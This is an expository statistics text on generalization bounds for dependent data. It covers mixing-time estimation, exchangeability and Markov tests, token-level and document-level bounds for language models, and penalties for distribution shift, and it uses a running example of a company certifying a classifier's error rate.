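(1/gap − 1) × ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ ln(4/π*)/gap

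At λ = 0.9, this puts the company's mixing time between 6 and 53 steps, and the true value is 13. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) avoids this range by estimating the mixing time directly, but in the worst case its guarantee requires more data, by a factor equal to the number of states.

Hsu and colleagues also construct a confidence interval for the gap whose endpoints contain no unknown quantities. It relies on the Markov property, which makes the accuracy of the estimated transition probabilities out of a state depend only on how often the chain visits that state in the log, however slowly the chain mixes. The interval is valid for any log length, but with the company's log it contains every possible gap, even if the cases are independent, because 200 visits to the error state are too few given the constants in the procedure.

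### Averaging over starting states

The worst-case mixing time counts a state that the chain almost never visits as heavily as the most common one. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (Wolfer and Alquier, 2024) proposes weighting each starting state by its long-run probability. The average mixing time at a threshold ξ is the first lag k at which β(k) is at most ξ. For the company at λ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.001, the average mixing time is 35 steps, compared with 66 from the worst starting state.

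Their estimator keeps every k-th case, compares how often each pair of states occurs consecutively in the shortened log with how often it would under independence, and adds up the absolute differences. For a finite chain, the data needed grow with the mixing time, the square of the number of states and 1/ξ², up to logarithms, and the bound doesn't include the probability of the rarest state. The method also works for some chains with infinitely many states, provided that the probabilities of rarer pairs of states fall fast enough. But the required log length depends on the worst-case mixing time or other unknown properties of the chain, so the company can't tell from the formula whether its log is long enough.

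This estimator isn't precise enough for blocking. With blocks of 100, the company has to show that β(100) is below about 0.0005. Keeping every hundredth case leaves 100 cases, of which about two are errors. The estimate is about 0.02 if the two errors are next to each other in this reduced log and 0.0008 if they aren't, and both are above 0.0005. The company therefore couldn't show that β(100) is small enough even if its cases were independent.

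Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, show that the need for data is not just a weakness of this estimator. Despite the title, they prove minimum log lengths. If an estimator has to place β within a fraction ε of the threshold ξ, then in the worst case it needs a log of order

mixing time × ln(1/(4δ)) / (ξε)²

The proof uses a chain whose state is a list of k plus or minus signs. At each step the oldest sign drops out and a new one joins the end, matching the dropped sign slightly more often than not. After k steps the whole list is new, and β(k) depends on how strong this bias towards matching is. Two chains whose biases differ by about ξε/√k have values of β(k) on opposite sides of the threshold. Each step provides one toss of a slightly biased coin, so telling the chains apart takes about k/(ξε)² steps, and k is also roughly the mixing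 time.

In their second construction, the state changes only rarely and the evidence is spread over all pairs of states, so the data needed also grows in proportion to the number of pairs. This requirement matches the guarantee by Wolfer and Alquier up to logarithmic factors, but only at a fixed threshold and for very small ε. The constants are too small to give the company a usable minimum amount of data. For example, the formula in the first result divides by 48π × e³⁴. But the results do show that halving the tolerance quadruples the data needed.

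### A regime that the log never visited

Suppose the company's classifier errs on 2% of cases in the present regime and on 30% in another, perhaps because a supplier changes its forms. Within each regime the cases are independent. At every step, the regime changes with probability 1 in 100,000. The chance that 10,000 cases contain no change is

(1 − 0.00001)^9,999 ≈ 90%

The two regimes are equally common in the long run, so the true long-run error rate is 16%. But about 45% of logs come entirely from the better regime. Such a log looks like 10,000 independent cases, so every estimate of λ is close to zero and the company reports about 3.2%. The real failure probability is therefore at least 45%, compared with the 5% the company allowed.

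The true λ is 0.99998. With this value, the formula for Markov chains gives an effective sample size of 0.1, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be when the log covers only one of two regimes. The company would need about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one regime change.

The interval by Hsu and colleagues would handle this correctly if the company listed the second regime as a possible state. The transition probabilities of an unvisited state are unknown, so the interval would include gaps near zero. But nothing in the log would lead the company to list that regime.

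The 3.2% can still be a valid limit on the error rate in the regime that produced the log. *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* describes a similar idea by Vladimir Pestov, who treats the data as coming from one component of a mixture and requires a good estimate only for that component.

The company then needs a separate upper bound on how often regimes change. If it would have recognised any change, seeing none in 10,000 cases rules out rates above about 3 per 10,000 cases with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of a change is 5% within the next 170 cases and 95% within the next 10,000. A later section covers how a change affects the guarantee.

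### Testing exchangeability as data arrive

The company could test whether there is any dependence instead of estimating it. Most such tests are tests of exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the data is equally likely. IID data are exchangeable, so evidence against exchangeability is also evidence against IID.

In 2003, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed testing exchangeability by betting. The test scores each new case for how unusual it is and ranks that score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each rank at fair odds. Under exchangeability, the capital is a martingale that never goes below zero, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A user can therefore check the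 capital after every case, stop at any time, and reject exchangeability if the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every case would produce far more false alarms.

Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues showed in 2022 that this scheme needs the ranks when outcomes are yes-or-no. If a gambler bets on the outcomes themselves, and the game must be fair or unfavourable under every exchangeable distribution, the capital can never grow. Ramdas and colleagues instead use a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the data under a weighted average of many Markov chains, and the denominator is the highest probability of the same data under any IID model. Under exchangeability the expected ratio is at most 1 whenever the company stops, so 20 is again a valid threshold.

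This test is powerful against the dependence it was designed for. At λ = 0.5, the ratio would typically pass 20 after a few hundred of the company's cases. Other kinds of dependence can escape it:

- Suppose the log is the earlier one from 20 hospitals, worth about 385 independent cases, and the hospitals follow one after another. Neighbouring cases are only weakly correlated, so the ratio would often stay below 20 for the whole log.
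- If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% halfway through the log, neighbouring cases have a correlation of only about 0.003, so the ratio will hardly ever pass 20. A gambler who bets on a change in the error rate could detect this easily, since the likelihood ratio in favour of the two rates over a single constant rate is about 40 million.

Some dependence can't be detected from the order of the data. If the cases from the 20 hospitals arrive in random order, the log is exactly exchangeable, but the effective sample size is still 385. The log with one case copied 10,000 times is exchangeable too. *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* notes that every exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID sequences, and a single log shows only one component of the mixture. The log from the better regime would also pass a test of exchangeability.

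So a company that uses the 3.2% limit whenever its log passes a test has no guarantee that the limit fails at most 5% of the time. An upper confidence limit on λ is more useful than a pass/fail result, because it gets larger when the log contains little evidence.

### Testing the Markov property

In 2020, Chengchun Shi and colleagues developed a test of the Markov property for sequential decision data. It fits one model that predicts later states from the present state and action, and another that predicts earlier ones. If the process is Markov, the errors of the two models are uncorrelated. Any correlation shows that the past contains information missing from the present state. In 2023, Yunzhe Zhou, Shi and colleagues adapted the approach to time series with many variables, using neural networks to learn the conditional distributions.

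The same test can help choose a state. The analyst first tests whether the latest observation is enough, then the latest two, and so on, and stops at the first number that passes. If none passes, the system probably has a hidden state.

This procedure can stop too early. An example is the two-state chain at λ = 0.5 when the operators restart the classifier after three errors in a row and a restart brings the chance of an error back to 1%. In 10,000 cases there are about 25 restarts. The first test compares cases that follow a single error, where the next error rate is 51%, with cases that follow at least two errors, where it is 34%. There are about 98 cases of the first kind and 75 of the second, so a test at the 5% level misses the difference in almost 40% of logs. The analyst would then conclude that one past outcome is enough to predict the next. A test that compared cases after two errors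 in a row with cases after three would almost never miss the difference, because the error rates are 51% and 1%.

Testing is harder when states are continuous. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that if a test of conditional independence keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every continuous distribution, its chance of detecting any particular dependence is also at most 5%. Useful tests therefore rely on further assumptions, for example that the fitted models approach the true conditional distributions quickly enough as the data grow. The reliability of a pass depends on those assumptions, which the company would have to justify separately.

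## Bounds for language models trained on dependent text

In text, almost every item depends on the ones before it, and a language model learns from this dependence. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 11 nats, so an upper bound on the loss of 11 nats or more is vacuous.

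The state of a process that generates text could be the whole preceding text, so nobody can estimate λ or β(k) for it the way the company tried to for its log. Researchers have counted documents instead of tokens as samples, bounded a different quantity, or assumed that the influence of earlier text fades.

### Documents as the independent units

If whole documents are IID, the classical proof works unchanged and bounds the expected loss per token on a new document from the same source. Because the model was trained on these documents, the bound also needs a union bound over all the models that training could have produced.

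Suppose each possible model h gets a share P(h) of the failure probability, fixed before anyone sees the data. If the shares add up to at most 1, the union bound still holds, and ln M becomes ln(1/P(h)). Giving larger shares to models with shorter files makes ln(1/P(h)) about b ln 2 for a model that compresses to b bits. With m documents and a loss whose range has width Δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

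The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the true token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The usual remedy is to mix the model's prediction with a small share α of the uniform distribution, which keeps the loss below ln(V/α) for a vocabulary of V tokens.

Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, as Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. With 200 parameters per document and 4 bits per parameter, the bound's margin over the training loss is about 17 times the range of the loss. To reduce the margin to a tenth of the range, the model would have to be compressed to about 0.03 bits per document. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* obtained informative bounds this way, but only for small models compressed so severely that they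 wrote ungrammatical text.

### Tokens as martingale differences

A corpus has far more tokens than documents, and Azuma's inequality allows a bound to use the number of tokens as its sample size. Let Dₖ be the expected loss on token k, given all earlier tokens, minus the actual loss on token k. Dₖ has mean zero given those earlier tokens, so it is a martingale difference however strongly each token depends on the ones before it.

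The proof replaces the factorisation line with a step that removes one factor at a time, starting from the end. For any positive s,

E[ exp(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) ] = E[ exp(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁)) × E[ exp(sDₙ) | tokens before n ] ]

Hoeffding's lemma applies to the inner expected value, which is therefore at most exp(s²Δ²/8). After n such steps the whole expression is at most exp(ns²Δ²/8), the same as for independent data. The margin is then also the same, with no mixing time or spectral gap in it:

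average of E[ loss on token k | tokens before k ] ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The drawback is that the left-hand side is now the average expected loss over the contexts that actually occurred, instead of the risk. The two can differ greatly, as in the log with one case copied 10,000 times. Suppose the classifier's true error rate is 50% but it happens to get the copied case right. The conditional chance of an error is 50% for the first case and zero for every later one, so the average is 0.005%. Azuma's limit of 1.2% holds for this average but does not limit the true error rate.

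Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for language models in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They obtained the first informative bounds for models used in practice, including Meta's LLaMA 2 family, with 2 bits per parameter and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is wrong. The last column below shows the formula's result for 2 bits per parameter and a loss between 0 and 1.

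| Model | Limit on loss (bits per token) | Limit on top-1 error | Approximate margin in the top-1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% | 6 points |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% | 9 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% | 20 points |
| Random guess | 14.97 | 99.99% | – |

The largest model has the worst bound even though it fits the text best, because its file is ten times as long as the smallest model's. These bounds are informative, but they don't rank the models by how well they predict.

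### Using the variance of the loss

Finzi and colleagues bound the same quantity with a variant of Freedman's inequality, which uses variance to refine Azuma's inequality, as Bernstein's does for Hoeffding's. They replace the variance, which depends on the unknown distribution of text, with a quantity computed by comparing the loss on each token with the expected loss under the model's own probabilities.

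They consider compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed amount of computation between model size and data to minimise the loss. This gives about 20 training tokens per parameter. Let C be the size of the compressed model, in nats per training token. With 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. The table gives, in nats, their worked example for a vocabulary of 50,000 and the same calculation for a model trained on ten times as many tokens.

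| Term | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, C ln V | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Variation of the loss, Σ√C with Σ about 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Smoothing the predictions, √(2C) | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Rounding the parameters | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total margin | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the limit in the example is about 3.8 nats. Azuma's inequality would replace the first two terms with at least 2.6 nats. The advantage over Azuma's inequality grows with more data, because the main term is proportional to C instead of √C. The second column assumes that rounding doesn't increase the loss by more after longer training. Strictly, the limit applies to the rounded and smoothed model, which a developer would not normally deploy.

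The title's claim about scale rests on two arguments of unequal strength. The first is a set of measurements on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At a fixed 4 bits per parameter, the variation and rounding terms shrink as the models grow, but they add up to only a fraction of a nat, and the two larger terms stay constant. Finzi and colleagues left out the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding failed.

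The other argument estimates how much information the model has taken from the text by adding up how far the loss during training exceeded the final loss. This estimate grows roughly with the square root of model size, so the information per token falls. For the Pythia models, this method gives worse bounds than counting bits, and it would give better ones only at about 20 to 30 billion parameters. The method also gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, because it subtracts the code length of the text given the model, and a shorter code may exist.

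### Contexts that occurred and contexts that did not

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers new draws of the next token in contexts from the corpus, but not different contexts. Suppose a corpus of ten billion tokens came from 20 hospitals. A model could predict well whenever the text names one of those hospitals and badly otherwise. Storing 20 names adds little to the model's compressed size, so the token bound would remain tight even though the model would fail on text from any other hospital.

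They give two reasons why the bounded quantity is still informative. First, several continuations are plausible in many contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on new draws just by reproducing the corpus. Second, they approximated the quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to draw new tokens, and found that its correlation with average accuracy on other tasks was 97.9%.

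The first reason rules out pure recitation but not the failure at hospital 21. The correlation is weak evidence because the GPT-2 models differ mainly in size, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate with accuracy.

The bounded quantity is relevant to some uses, such as antibody design. Biologists start from a known sequence and consider which mutations to try, so they may want predictions for the same contexts that appear in the training data. For three models of antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues found bounds of 1.62 to 2.41 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for random guessing.

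Testing the finished model on documents it has not seen is an easier way to bound its loss on new documents. The bound for one fixed model then applies, and it doesn't include the file size. With 10,000 independent documents and smoothing that keeps the loss below 13 nats, its margin is about 0.16 nats. Bounds computed from training data are instead meant to explain why training on a corpus doesn't lead to severe overfitting.

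### Marton couplings and the language model as a Markov chain

The remaining approach limits the dependence itself, often using a Marton coupling to measure how far a change at one point spreads through the sequence. The coupling compares two runs of a process that agree up to step i − 1 and differ at step i. It generates both continuations together, each with its correct distribution, and is designed to make them agree again. For every pair of steps i and j, the mixing matrix Γ gives the largest probability that two such runs differ at step j.

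For independent data, the two runs can agree immediately after step i, so Γ is the identity matrix. In the company's repeat-or-redraw chain, both runs can redraw at the same steps and get the same new outcome, so they still differ after k steps with probability λᵏ.

Paulin's version of McDiarmid's inequality multiplies the most that each item can change the average by Γ, so that a change also counts for its later effects. For a Markov chain, he groups the steps into blocks and obtains a single factor,

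τ_min = smallest value of τ(ε) × ((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))²

where τ(ε) is the number of steps after which any two starting states lead to distributions within ε of each other. The effective sample size is n/τ_min. At λ = 0.9, τ_min is about 59 and the company's limit is 11.4%, compared with 7.3% from Hoeffding's inequality for chains. Even for independent data τ_min is 4, so the margin is twice as wide as necessary. In return, the method covers any quantity that no single item can change much, such as a loss that depends on a window of tokens.

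In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) apply this method to text. They also describe the model itself as a Markov chain whose state is the text in its context window. A model with two possible tokens and a window of three has 14 states. They estimate that GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ training tokens.

This description is exact, but it applies to text the model generates, not text people write. How quickly the prompt stops affecting the generated text depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the next token more or less random. In the paper's two-token example, the chain needed about 300 steps to reach its long-run distribution at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not done so after a million steps. The paper's general upper bound on this time is useless for a real model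 because it depends on the probability of the least likely transition over a full window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, that probability is below 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰.

Their bound for training concerns the total variation distance between the true next-token probabilities and the model's, averaged over new text from the same process. The margin is proportional to the norm of Γ and to 1/√N for N training tokens. Three features limit its use:

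- The empirical side of the inequality also contains the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real text.
- It assumes that every token has at least some fixed positive probability after every possible past.
- It applies to one given model and has no term for the choice among models, so it doesn't cover a model trained on the same text.

When researchers generate prompts from a known Markov chain, they can compute the true probabilities. In such experiments, the errors of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the prompt length, as a companion theorem predicts, but Llama 2's did not. Chains that mixed more slowly were harder to learn from short prompts, but the difference faded after about 20 observations. Slow mixing therefore seems to delay learning at the start, whereas the theorem multiplies the error by a mixing factor at every length.

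### How context length enters the bound

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) bounds a trained model's expected loss on new sequences minus its training loss, averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn. The data are N independent sequences of T tokens each, from a process with finite memory. Because the bound is on an average over training sets, it doesn't give a limit that holds with 95% confidence for a particular trained model.

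In their Theorem 1, ρ stands for the context length, the number of earlier tokens that the model uses:

expected gap ≤ ( 2B(1 + 2ρ) + ln d ) × √( τ_min × I / (2NT) )

Here d is the vocabulary size, and the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities lie between −B and B. I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained model, a measure of how much can be learned about the data from the model.

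The proof starts with the change of measure from the PAC-Bayes proof. It compares the training data given the model with training data drawn independently of the model, which produces the term I. The next step requires a limit on how much the loss on each sequence can change when one token changes. Changing a token alters its own loss by at most 2B + ln d and the losses of the next ρ tokens, whose contexts contain it, by at most 4B each. These amounts add up to the bracketed term in the formula, and McDiarmid's inequality for Markov chains contributes τ_min.

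The limit therefore grows with the square root of τ_min and, for long contexts, almost in proportion to ρ. With B = 10 and d = 8,000, doubling the context from 64 to 128 tokens nearly doubles the bracket. If I and τ_min stay the same, keeping the same limit then requires about four times as many training tokens. Doubling the context from one token to two requires only 2.5 times as many.

However, the proof takes τ_min from single tokens, which is valid only if the tokens form a Markov chain, meaning that the latest token contains everything useful for predicting the next. If the next token also depends on earlier ones, the formula can fail. Suppose the first two tokens are coin tosses, 0 or 1, and each later token is the sum of the two before it, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Neighbouring tokens are independent, so τ_min is 4, as for independent data. Yet the first two tokens determine the whole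 sequence, which is all zeros with probability 1/4.

Suppose a learner trains on one sequence. It gives 0 a probability of 90% at every step if the sequence is all zeros, and 50% otherwise. Its expected gap is about 0.27 nats, however long the sequence is, which exceeds the limit of about 0.12 that the formula gives for 10,000 tokens.

The refinement in Kavian and colleagues' Lemma 1 avoids this problem by using the last ρ tokens as the state:

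expected gap ≤ ( 2B + ln d ) × √( τ̃_min × I / (2NT) )

where τ̃_min is the same factor computed for these longer states. In the coin-toss example the states never forget, so the limit is infinite, as it should be. The proof bounds the sequence of losses directly, so the explicit factor ρ disappears.

Context length still affects the bound through τ̃_min. For the first ρ − 1 steps, the new state contains at least one token of the starting state, so two different starting states can't lead to the same distribution. τ̃_min is therefore at least 4ρ, even for independent tokens, and the bound grows at least as fast as √ρ. Keeping the bound the same when the context doubles takes at least twice as many tokens, compared with four times as many under the original bound. For independent tokens and a context of 128, the refined bound is about 16 times smaller than the original.

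The refined limit can still be very large. If the information I were as high as 0.1 nats per training token, about the size of the compressed model in the compute-optimal example, the limit would be about 150 nats, whereas a uniform guess over 8,000 tokens has a loss of about 9 nats. Because I can be infinite when the parameters are continuous, Kavian and colleagues also replace it with the information in a compressed model that has nearly the same gap. For a simple self-attention model, the refined limit then grows as ρ√τ̃_min, or at least as fast as ρ^1.5.

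### Experiments with longer contexts

Kavian and colleagues say their experiments test the general pattern, not the formula. They trained a transformer with about 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, using contexts of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts lowered both training and test loss, but training loss fell more, so the gap between them widened. The test loss stopped improving as contexts neared 128 tokens.

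Every run had the same number of training steps, but runs with longer contexts predicted more tokens. Each step used 64 windows, and the model predicted every token in a window, so the run with contexts of 128 made about 82 million predictions and the run with contexts of 2 made about 1.3 million. Some of the wider gap may therefore come from more training on the same stories.

The experiment on ETTh2, hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, avoids this problem because the model predicts one value per window. The test loss fell from 0.82 to 0.73 nats as the context grew from 2 to about 32 hours, and rose slightly with longer contexts. The gap grew from about 0.07 to 0.17.

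In a separate analysis, Kavian and colleagues looked for the point at which more history stops helping. They trained models on histories of 1 to 168 hours, using all seven variables in the data, and compared them on later periods. A history of 24 hours had the lowest average loss, and longer ones gave no statistically supported improvement. Because 34 hours was almost as good, they describe 24 hours as the main scale of useful memory within a broad plateau. This figure isn't the order of a Markov process, since a model may fail to use information that is present.

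### Hidden topics

In another recent bound, longer contexts help because they reveal what a document is about. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) use the example of friends who meet in a bar and order something. "Beer" is a likely next word only if the reader remembers the bar. They model this dependence with a hidden topic that changes the word probabilities throughout the document, rather than with long memory. Each token then depends on only a few tokens before it once the topic is given, but the whole document remains informative when the topic is unknown.

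The documents are IID, and training uses only the last token of each. The bounded quantity is the expected excess loss on the last token of a new document, compared with a predictor that knows the topic and the true probabilities. For n documents of T tokens and a vocabulary of W, it is at most of order

W/n + n^(−a) + T^(−b) + W^(−c)

up to logarithmic factors. The terms come from learning the vocabulary, learning the rules that all documents share, inferring the topic from the document itself, and working with a finite vocabulary. The exponents depend on the dimension and smoothness of the functions involved. In a favourable case where the topic affects how each token depends on the previous r tokens, b is 1/(1 + r). At r = 4, halving the topic term takes documents 32 times as long.

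This is consistent with the wider gap in Kavian and colleagues' experiments, because the loss on new text can fall while the training loss falls faster. Kong and colleagues don't present their process as realistic text. It gives every word a non-negligible chance at every position, but in real text most words are practically impossible in any given sentence.

### Finite memory and mixing in real text

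A fixed context window limits how much earlier text the model can use, but the author can draw on text from before the window. The name of a character or a definition in a contract may determine a word thousands of tokens later. Such long-range dependence is easy to miss when measuring average loss. If 1% of tokens depended on such distant text, and ignoring it raised the loss on each of them by 3 nats, the average loss would rise by only 0.03 nats.

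Lotfi and colleagues compared bounds for GPT-2 models restricted to different context lengths. The bound was 11.1 bits with one previous token, 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024. This suggests that short contexts account for most of the average performance, but not that longer contexts are irrelevant. For Markov chains estimated by counting, the bound was 10.5 bits with one previous token and 22.4 with four. It rose because the longer chain's table of counts takes much more space to store, not because of how far dependence in the text extends.

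Mixing is harder to defend than finite memory. The mixing times in these bounds depend on the two most different starting states. If one document begins in French and another in English, their next-token distributions will still hardly overlap 1,000 tokens later. Text reliably stops depending on what came before only where one document ends and an unrelated one begins, so the mixing time is about as long as a document. For documents of 1,000 tokens, τ_min is at least about 4,000, and the effective sample size is at most a quarter of the number of documents, so the Markov approach loses the advantage of counting tokens instead of documents.

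Even separate documents are not always independent, since websites copy each other and many articles report the same event. Of the three approaches, only the martingale bound remains valid despite such copying, because it doesn't cover new contexts.

### What a limit on next-token loss says about use

A limit of 3.8 nats per token means that the model gives the correct token a probability of at least 2.2%, as a geometric average. The training loss of 2 nats corresponds to 13.5%. A uniform guess would give 0.002%, so the limit shows that the model has learned a great deal, but a model that writes poorly could also meet it.

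Rare mistakes barely change the average loss. If a model gave the wrong dose of a drug once in a million tokens, and each mistake added 5 nats of loss, its average loss would rise by 0.000005 nats. The margins in this section are all far too large to rule out such an increase.

The loss also measures how well a model predicts existing text, whereas a deployed model generates its own. Finzi and colleagues leave open how a next-token guarantee extends to whole sequences and suggest that the quality of generated text may be a more relevant target. *Towards Understanding Multi-Round Large Language Model Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors grow over successive rounds of generation, a problem discussed in a later section.

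A model can become more useful while its next-token loss rises. Lotfi and colleagues found worse bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA 2 than for the original models. Meta had trained the chat versions further to improve their dialogue, and that training made them worse at predicting ordinary web text.

A company that wants to deploy a language model should therefore define failure for a whole response or conversation. If it fixes the model and tests it on independent conversations, the bound for one fixed model applies despite the dependence among tokens within each conversation. Conversations with the same customer would again form a group.

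## When deployment data differ from the training data

Dependence widens the margin of a bound, and more data shrink it again. At λ = 0.9 the company's limit is 7.3% with 10,000 cases and about 2.5% with a million. A distribution shift adds a term of another kind. If the log comes from a distribution P and the deployment cases come from Q, then

error rate under Q ≤ R̂(h) + margin + penalty for the shift

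and more cases from P don't reduce the penalty. The bounds below differ in how they measure the distance from P to Q, and therefore in what the company has to know about its future cases.

### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler penalties

The simplest penalty is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. A classifier's error rate is the probability of an event, so it can differ between P and Q by at most this distance. For other bounded losses, the expected loss can differ by at most the distance times the range of the loss, by a lemma in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2017).

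If the distance is 0.05, the company's limit for independent cases rises from 3.2% to 8.2%. Even with a million cases, the limit would be 7.1%. No smaller penalty is valid for every shift of this size, because the classifier may get all of the extra 5% of cases wrong.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which PAC-Bayes bounds apply to distributions over models, can also measure a shift in the data. The analyst considers every Q whose divergence from P is at most some number of nats (a "ball" around P) and reports the worst error rate among them. One route goes through Pinsker's inequality, which Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, use to bound their own measure of shift:

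total variation distance ≤ √(divergence/2)

A divergence of 0.01 nats then allows a distance of 0.071, which would take an error rate of 2% to 9.1%. A direct calculation does much better. If we record only whether the classifier errs on each case, the divergence can't increase, so the new error rate q must satisfy

q ln(q/0.02) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.98) ≤ 0.01

The largest solution is about 4.3%, which Q reaches if it makes every error about 2.1 times as likely. The same calculation gives 6.0% if it starts from the 3.2% limit instead of the observed 2%. Pinsker's inequality, like Hoeffding's, is loose for error rates far from 50%.

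The smaller penalty depends on the strong assumption that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is finite. The divergence is infinite if Q can produce something that P never does. For example, if one deployment image in a thousand comes from a new scanner that stamps its name in the corner, the total variation distance may be only 0.001, but no Kullback–Leibler ball of finite size contains the new distribution.

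### A divergence that a classifier can estimate

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, raise two objections to total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it covers every event, including events that have nothing to do with the models under consideration. They compare only the sets of inputs on which two models in the class disagree. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any such set (half of the divergence as they define it). Let J, the joint error, be the smallest value of "error rate under P plus error rate under Q" that any single model in the class achieves. Then for every model h in the class,

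error rate of h under Q ≤ error rate of h under P + D + J

The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves J:

1. If h errs on a deployment case, either h* errs too or the two models disagree. So the error rate of h under Q is at most that of h* plus the probability, under Q, that they disagree.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree at most D more often under Q than under P.
3. Whenever they disagree under P, at least one of them errs in a yes-or-no task. The probability of disagreement under P is therefore at most the sum of their two error rates there.

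Adding these up gives the bound.

The company can estimate D without labels. It mixes logged inputs with deployment inputs, marks each one's source, and trains a second classifier to tell them apart. If the best achievable accuracy is a, with equal numbers from both sources, the estimate of D is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 50% therefore means no detectable shift, and 60% means a penalty of 20 percentage points. The second classifier has to come from a class that can represent which inputs two models disagree on.

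A badly trained second classifier makes the shift look smaller than it is, so this estimate can be too low to give a safe bound. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the linear classifier in their experiments gives a lower bound on the divergence, but the theorem needs an upper bound. They also left out the theorem's term for the limited number of unlabelled inputs because they had many. With their 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled product reviews per domain and a hypothesis class with a VC dimension of 1,601, the missing term is about 9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative when that term is included.

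In one experiment, classifiers learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones using a mixture of apparel reviews and reviews of another product, and were then tested on apparel. The approximate bound, which was not offered as a numerical limit, had roughly the same shape as the measured error. Classifiers made more errors when the other product was more distant from apparel, and the mixture that minimised the bound also gave a low measured error.

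The joint error J is harder to estimate than D, because it takes labelled cases from deployment. Suppose a supplier starts using an old code with a new meaning, so that the correct label changes for 5% of inputs but the inputs look the same as before. Then D is zero, and the second classifier can do no better than guess. But every model gets these inputs wrong either before or after the change, so J is at least 5%. If the company's classifier handled them correctly before, its error rate rises from 2% to 7%, and the company couldn't detect the rise from any amount of unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled cases from deployment wouldn't need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

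If a company only wants to certify one fixed classifier, a small labelled sample from deployment is often more useful than the old log. With ten errors in 500 such cases, the kl inequality bounds the error rate at 3.9%, with no penalty for shift. The same inequality gives 2.4% for the old log, but the total variation distance between the old and deployment distributions must be added to that. The old log therefore gives the tighter bound only if the company can show that this distance is below about 0.015.

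### When the mix of cases changes

A shift often leaves each kind of case as it was and changes only how common it is. Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of ordinary cases and 21% of unusual ones, and 5% of the logged cases are unusual. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. If unusual cases rise to 20% in deployment, it becomes 5%. In general,

change in error rate = (change in the share of unusual cases) × (difference between the two error rates)

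which here is 0.15 × 20 points, or 3 points. The table compares this identity with the two distances, starting from a 2% error rate and leaving out the sampling margin. It assumes that an observer could always tell the two kinds of case apart.

| Measure of the shift | Size | Worst error rate it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.15 | 17% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.14 nats | 13% |
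| Mix identity, with both error rates known | 15 points more unusual cases | 5% |

Bounds based on the distances must hold even if all the extra probability falls on errors. The identity doesn't require this allowance, but to use it the company has to know the error rate on each kind of case and assume that these rates stay the same.

The company can estimate both error rates from its log, which holds 95 errors in 9,500 ordinary cases and 105 in 500 unusual ones. If it splits its 5% failure probability equally between the two estimates, Hoeffding's bound gives upper limits of 2.4% for ordinary cases and 27.1% for unusual ones. When 20% of cases are unusual, the upper limit on the overall error rate is 7.3%. More logged cases would bring that limit down towards 5%, but not below it.

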